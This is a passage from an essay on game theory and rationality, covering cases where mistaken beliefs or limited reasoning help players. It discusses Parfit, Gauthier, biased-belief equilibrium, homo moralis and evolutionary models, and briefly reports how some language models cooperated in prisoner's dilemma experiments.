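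These rates depend heavily on the set-up, and differences in instructions, payoffs or opponents can matter more than the difference between two models. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemmas it played without reasoning. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected.

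### Teaching or exploiting the weaker player

Teaching players to reason better would end only some of this cooperation. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants only points and cooperated out of haste should defect after more thought. In Proto and colleagues' repeated game, better reasoning would probably lead the weaker groups to cooperate more. Teaching one player backward induction in the centipede game might change nothing, since Levitt and colleagues' best reasoners already understood it and passed anyway. Telling both players that they face an expert who always stops would have a larger effect.

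How much an opponent can gain by exploiting a cooperative player depends on whether the player responds to defection. According to Affonso, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. It nearly always cooperated in the first of the ten rounds. If it did so and then cooperated 4.5 per cent of the time, an opponent who always defected would average about 16 points a game, roughly half of what steady mutual cooperation would bring. The same opponent would gain more against Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated more often after a defection in the same games.

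In the centipede game, even a player who ends up with the smaller share can gain from the other's willingness to pass. If Ann passes every time and Ben stops on turn 6, he gets $128 and she gets $32, eight times what she would have got by stopping at the start.

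## Agents that gain from mistaken beliefs

When a sound player meets a mistaken one, the sound player usually does better, as the corrected Ann does against Ben. But a mistaken player can do better than a sound one if others can tell how she thinks and treat her differently because of it, or if she mostly meets players who think as she does.

### Making oneself irrational

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, under a sound theory of rationality, it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer affect him, so he has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is therefore rational for the man to take the drug, even though he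 behaves irrationally while it lasts.

A mistaken belief could also help someone in a prisoner's dilemma. If others can see what kind of player Ann is, and cooperate only with those who will cooperate in return, she will do better if she is someone who cooperates even when defecting would benefit her more. She could become such a person by coming to believe a different theory of rationality. It can therefore be rational, according to a true theory, to believe a false one. Parfit didn't think this counted against the true theory, since it is about how to act and doesn't imply that people who believe it will do well.

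David Gauthier, a philosopher who used the prisoner's dilemma to explain morality, drew a stronger conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act with the best results for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they recognise as another constrained maximiser and defect against everyone else. He argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

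Whether this pays depends on how well people recognise each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind and cooperates while he defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the averages are:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
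- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where r is the constrained share of the population. This means p must be more than three times q if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times q if only one person in ten is. In the half-constrained population, with a p of 90 per cent and a q of 20 per cent, constrained maximisers average 1.35 points and straightforward ones 1.2. If q rises to 40 per cent, constrained maximisers average 1.25 points and straightforward ones 1.4.

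The main objection is that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a rational disposition. Suppose Ann correctly recognises Ben as a constrained maximiser, and he is about to cooperate. Her disposition has already secured his cooperation, and she would now get 3 points by defecting but only 2 by cooperating. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

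Parfit answered with a story about two people on an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. She can free herself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, since it would then be pointless to threaten her. But suppose he threatens her by mistake, and both will die if she ignores him. It was rational for her to become disposed to ignore threats, but it seems absurd to say it is rational to ignore this one.

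In 1994 Gauthier narrowed his claim, arguing that an agent should carry out a plan only if she can still expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. Ann meets this condition, unlike the woman on the island, because she gets 2 points by cooperating and would have got 1 as a known defector. A causal decision theorist would still say that Ann should defect, since Ben will cooperate either way.

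Cooperators can sometimes do well without recognising anyone, if players are free to stay out of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes on people who expect others to behave as they do themselves. Cooperators expect cooperation, so they are keener to play, while defectors expect defection and tend to stay out.

Suppose half the population always chooses to play and cooperates, while the other half chooses to play only one time in ten and defects. If either player stays out, both get 1.5 points. Cooperators then average about 1.68 points and defectors 1.57. The defectors underestimate what they would earn by playing, since one who always played would average about 2.2. If they all realized this and always played, they would average 2 points and the cooperators only 1. In Orbell and Dawes's experiments, people who intended to cooperate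 earned more when they could opt out, and under some conditions they earned more than those who intended to defect.

### An advantage for the limited player

A player with limited abilities can also gain an advantage over an unlimited one without being mistaken about anything. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a long repeated game between a player who must use a finite automaton and an opponent with no such limit. The automaton must be connected, meaning that it can get from any of its states to any other, so nothing the opponent does while exploring it can have permanent consequences.

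The unlimited player does best against every such machine by finding out how it works and then playing the best reply to it. This makes her predictable, so the limited player can choose a machine against which her best reply is also very good for him. Gilboa and Samet describe this as blackmail.

For example, suppose Ben's machine repeats a cycle of cooperating for two rounds and defecting in the third, as long as Ann cooperates. If she defects, it defects until she has cooperated twice more and then restarts the cycle. The table shows what Ann can get in the long run with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

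| Ann's plan | Points before the cycle starts again | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 |
| Defect in round one of each cycle | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Defect in round two of each cycle | 2, 3, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Defect in round three of each cycle | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Always defect | The cycle never starts again | 1.00 |

Ann does best by always cooperating, even though Ben defects a third of the time. He averages 2.33 points, more than he would get from steady mutual cooperation. Ann would like to threaten to defect until Ben chooses a fairer machine, but he knows she will always adapt to whatever machine he has.

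This advantage depends on the players sharing some interests. Gilboa and Samet show that if one player's gain is always the other's loss, the unlimited player can hold any machine to the score it could have guaranteed itself.

### False beliefs that an opponent can see

Ben's machine commits him to a way of playing, and a false belief can do the same. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study players who each have a fixed way of misjudging what the other will do. A pair of biases is in equilibrium if each player makes the best reply to what they believe the other is doing, and neither would earn more real points with a different bias once the other player had noticed the change in behaviour and responded.

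In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection meets these conditions. Defecting is the best reply to any move by the opponent, so it is also the best reply to any false belief about that move. But Heller and Winter show that cooperation becomes possible if each player can also withdraw, which gives both players nothing. Their example uses payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0, and it works in the same way with 3, 2, 1 and 0:

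| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann withdraws** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that whenever one player intends to cooperate, the other wrongly believes that the first intends to withdraw. Both players judge the chance of defection correctly.

1. Ben plans to cooperate, and Ann thinks he will withdraw. She expects nothing whatever she does, so cooperating is as good as any other move. Ben reasons in the same way about her, and both cooperate.
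2. Now suppose that Ann loses her bias. She sees that Ben will cooperate and wants to defect.
3. Ben notices that she might defect. Against someone who may defect and will otherwise withdraw, his only best reply is to defect too.
4. Ann gets at most 1 point, when she would have got 2 if she had kept her false belief.

When Ann alone corrected her reasoning in the single prisoner's dilemma, she gained a point and Ben lost two. Here the correction hurts Ann as well, because Ben can see it.

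The example is fragile, however, because Ann is indifferent among all three moves when she expects Ben to withdraw. Even a tiny reward for defecting against someone who withdraws would end the cooperation. Ann also thinks Ben is more likely to withdraw the more likely he is to cooperate. Heller and Winter consider such beliefs implausible and exclude them from their main definition.

In their version of the traveler's dilemma, a little optimism is enough to sustain high claims. Claims run from 1 to 100 points, again with a bonus and penalty of 2, and the only Nash equilibrium is still for both to make the lowest claim. Suppose each player wrongly shifts half the probability that the other will claim 99 to a claim of 100. If both plan to claim 99, each thinks the other is equally likely to claim 99 or 100. Each then expects a claim of 99 to earn 100 points on average, and no other claim to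 earn more. Both claim 99 and get 99 points. A player without the bias would be tempted to claim 98, but the other would anticipate this and claim less too. Heller and Winter prove that neither player could get more than 99 points by changing their bias.

A mistaken belief can also benefit one player at the other's expense. In the earlier market, each unit earns 120 minus total output, so two sound firms make 40 units each and earn 1,600 each. If Ann's firm is convinced, whatever the evidence, that Ben's will produce nothing, it makes 60 units, which would be best if it were alone in the market. Ben's firm sees this and cuts its output to 30, its best reply. Ann's firm then earns 1,800 and Ben's earns 900, so their combined earnings fall from 3,200 to 2,700. If Ben's firm hadn't noticed and had kept making 40 units, Ann's would have earned only 1,200. If each firm were convinced that the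 other would produce nothing, they would make 120 units between them and earn nothing.

### When like meets like

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can seem worthwhile to Ann if she falsely believes that Ben's move depends on hers, but not if she is only mistaken about which move he will make. People who falsely believe in such a dependence can benefit from it even if others can't detect the belief, provided that those who share it meet each other often enough.

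Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives natural selection would favour if nobody could observe anyone else's. Their answer depends on σ, which measures how much more likely a player is to meet a given type if she belongs to it herself. If people meet at random, σ is 0. For a very rare type, σ is the chance of meeting another of the same type. Between siblings, σ is 1/2, because a child with a rare inherited trait almost always got it from only one parent, and each sibling had an even chance of inheriting it too.

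In Alger and Weibull's model, a player they call *homo moralis* gives some weight, κ, to what she would get if the other player did as she does, and the rest to what she will actually get. They prove that, under certain conditions, selection favours players whose κ equals σ, a measure of how much more likely players are to meet their own type than chance would predict. A population of such players already behaves in the way that would earn a rare newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best do as well as they do.

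With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, κ works the same way as α, the sense of influence in quasi-magical thinking. By cooperating, Ann gains 1 point if Ben does as she does and loses 1 point if his move is fixed. She therefore cooperates if κ is above 1/2 and is indifferent if it equals 1/2, whatever she expects Ben to do.

Selection gives the same threshold. A few cooperators in a population of defectors meet each other with probability σ and average 2σ points, while the defectors average almost exactly 1. The cooperators therefore do better if σ is above 1/2. A few defectors in a population of cooperators average σ × 1 + (1 − σ) × 3, or 3 − 2σ, while the cooperators average almost exactly 2, so the defectors do worse if σ is above 1/2.

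This fits the threshold of 3/4 for an evidential reasoner. A cooperator's and a defector's chances of meeting their own type average (1 + σ)/2, which is 3/4 when σ is 1/2.

A quasi-magical thinker whose α equals σ makes the same choices as Alger and Weibull's moral player. She is wrong if she thinks her choice affects her opponent's, but σ does measure the correlation between their choices, which arises because people who think alike tend to meet. If σ is 0.6, a rare group of such thinkers among defectors averages 1.2 points. If Ann alone saw her mistake and defected, she would average 2.2, because most of her opponents would still cooperate. If the whole group saw the mistake and defected, each member would average 1.

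When the gain from defecting depends on the other player's move, the favoured behaviour can be to cooperate only some of the time. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, Alger and Weibull's players always defect if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Siblings, with a κ of 1/2, would cooperate two-thirds of the time.

Outside the family, σ may be fairly low. Alger and Weibull imagine a class of 100 business students, 40 of whom pick up new values from a teacher. If half of all graduates choose a classmate as a business partner, σ is about 0.2. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, selection would favour defection among these partners, so the same person could be cooperative with family and selfish in business.

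*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main theorem and a way to repair the theorem. The repaired result fails if players can choose at random or settle into different roles. When they can choose at random, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which a player gives some weight to the other's payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an altruist has the same threshold for cooperating. If Ann cooperates, she loses 1 point and Ben gains 2, so cooperating is worthwhile if she values his points at least half as much as her own.

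### When the mistake is cheap

People also cooperate with strangers they don't expect to meet again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip in a restaurant they never plan to revisit. One explanation is that people can't be sure which meetings are one-off, and mistaking a repeated meeting for a one-off does them more harm than the opposite mistake. Delton and Krasnow (2014) describe someone who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at an airport, though sharing would have been a very small sacrifice, and loses a job because the stranger turns out to be the head of the department.

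Suppose that Ann meets someone who plays tit-for-tat. If the meeting is repeated, it will last ten rounds on average, and she can expect 20 points from playing tit-for-tat herself, compared with 12 from always defecting. If it lasts only one round, she loses 1 point by cooperating. She should therefore cooperate if the chance of a repeated meeting is above 1/9. If the chance is 15 per cent, in 100 such meetings she loses 1 point in each of 85 and gains 8 in each of the other 15, a net gain of 35 points.

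In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents. Each agent got an imperfect clue about whether it would meet its partner once or repeatedly. It played tit-for-tat if the clue was above its inherited threshold, and otherwise always defected. Agents with higher scores left more offspring. Over 10,000 generations, many populations evolved to cooperate even when the clue pointed strongly to a single meeting.

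Ann can behave like this without a false belief, because she can be right to cooperate even if she thinks a meeting is probably a one-off. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, show that once the agents' psychology is specified, selection in this kind of model leads to the same behaviour as unbiased rational choice. The habit becomes a mistake only when people have good evidence that they won't meet again, such as an experimenter's guarantee.

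The result also depends on which strategies are available. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, repeated the simulations with more strategies and found that cooperation in single meetings could almost disappear. Delton and colleagues had allowed only tit-for-tat and constant defection, so no agent could defect at the start of a repeated relationship and then cooperate.

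Zefferman cites an example of how cooperation can break down. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, ordinary tit-for-tat scores only 15 points against it because the two take turns defecting. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, scores 18 against it and so spreads. But the suspicious strategy then spreads too, because it scores 21 against the forgiving one, which scores only 20 against itself. Two suspicious players always defect against each other.

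Zefferman concludes that repeated meetings can lead to many patterns of behaviour, and that people would do better to learn the local norm than to cooperate automatically. Zimmermann and Efferson add that cooperation in single meetings doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust when they learn more about how long a relationship will last.

### Which mistakes survive

The players in these models keep their biases however much evidence they see. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised September 2025) studies people who learn from experience but whose model of the world rules out the truth. Each person adjusts the model to fit the evidence as well as it can, then plays the best reply according to that model. People can tell which group an opponent belongs to, and models whose users earn higher real payoffs become more common.

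He and Libgober apply this to the centipede game, with players who lump all of an opponent's decisions together. In the version that economists tested on chess players, suppose Ann always passes and Ben passes on turns 2 and 4 but stops on turn 6. Ann notices only that he passes two-thirds of the time. On turn 5, she thinks passing gives her a 2/3 chance of $256 and a 1/3 chance of $32, an average of about $181. Stopping would give her only $64, so she passes. Ben correctly expects her to pass, and waits until turn 6 to stop.

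Ann gets $32 and Ben $128, whereas sound players who are certain of each other's soundness get $4 and $1. Ann's belief matches the average she has observed, so more games of the same kind won't correct it. If someone told her that Ben always stops on turn 6, she would stop on turn 5 and get $64. Ben would then want to stop on turn 4, and cooperation would begin to break down. According to He and Libgober, players who reason by such averages can invade a sound population, and the two kinds can then coexist in proportions that depend on the payoffs.

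He and Libgober also show that people who use a mistaken model may earn less than sound players against every kind of opponent while they are few, but more on average once they are the majority. This can happen because the model's users learn different things from playing one another than from playing sound opponents, and what they learn may lead them to more profitable beliefs. Someone with one fixed false belief can't benefit this way.

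Learning can also make it easier for some mistaken beliefs to enter a population. A fixed belief may help in one game and hurt in another, but agents who learn within a flexible model can behave differently in each. The most successful invader that He and Libgober construct is a model whose users have something like an illusion of control, because they think that results depend only on their own strategy. In each game they settle on the strategy that has worked best for them, which is also the best one to commit to against a sound opponent who adapts.

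Most of these advantages disappear if other players can't see the mistaken belief. Suppose Ann loses her bias in the game with withdrawal, and Ben notices with probability d. She gets 1 point if he notices and 3 if he doesn't, an average of 3 − 2d. Keeping the bias gives her 2, so she is better off losing it if Ben would notice less than half the time. Heller and Winter find that all their results hold if players are likely enough to notice such a change, but only some hold if players are unlikely to notice. In Alger and Weibull's model, motives are always hidden, so any advantage from unselfish motives depends on a positive σ. If people meet at random, σ is 0 and selection favours selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma.

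Mimics can destroy the advantage of constrained maximisers even when dispositions are usually visible. If half of Gauthier's population are constrained maximisers who recognise each other 90 per cent of the time, they earn more than straightforward maximisers as long as they are fooled less than 30 per cent of the time. Above that rate, the mimics earn more and become more common. When only a quarter of the population is constrained, the limit falls to 18 per cent. FairBot avoids this problem by proving what its opponent will do, but people usually have to judge by appearances.

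Learning can either remove a bias or strengthen it. In repeated play, Ann would see that Ben always cooperates and never withdraws, which should correct her belief about him. But if she looks only at her score, she may find that she scores lower whenever she doubts the belief. Heller and Winter suggest that people protect useful biases by avoiding certain sources of information or by committing to a religion or ideology. These habits can also show others what people believe, which helps them benefit from the bias.
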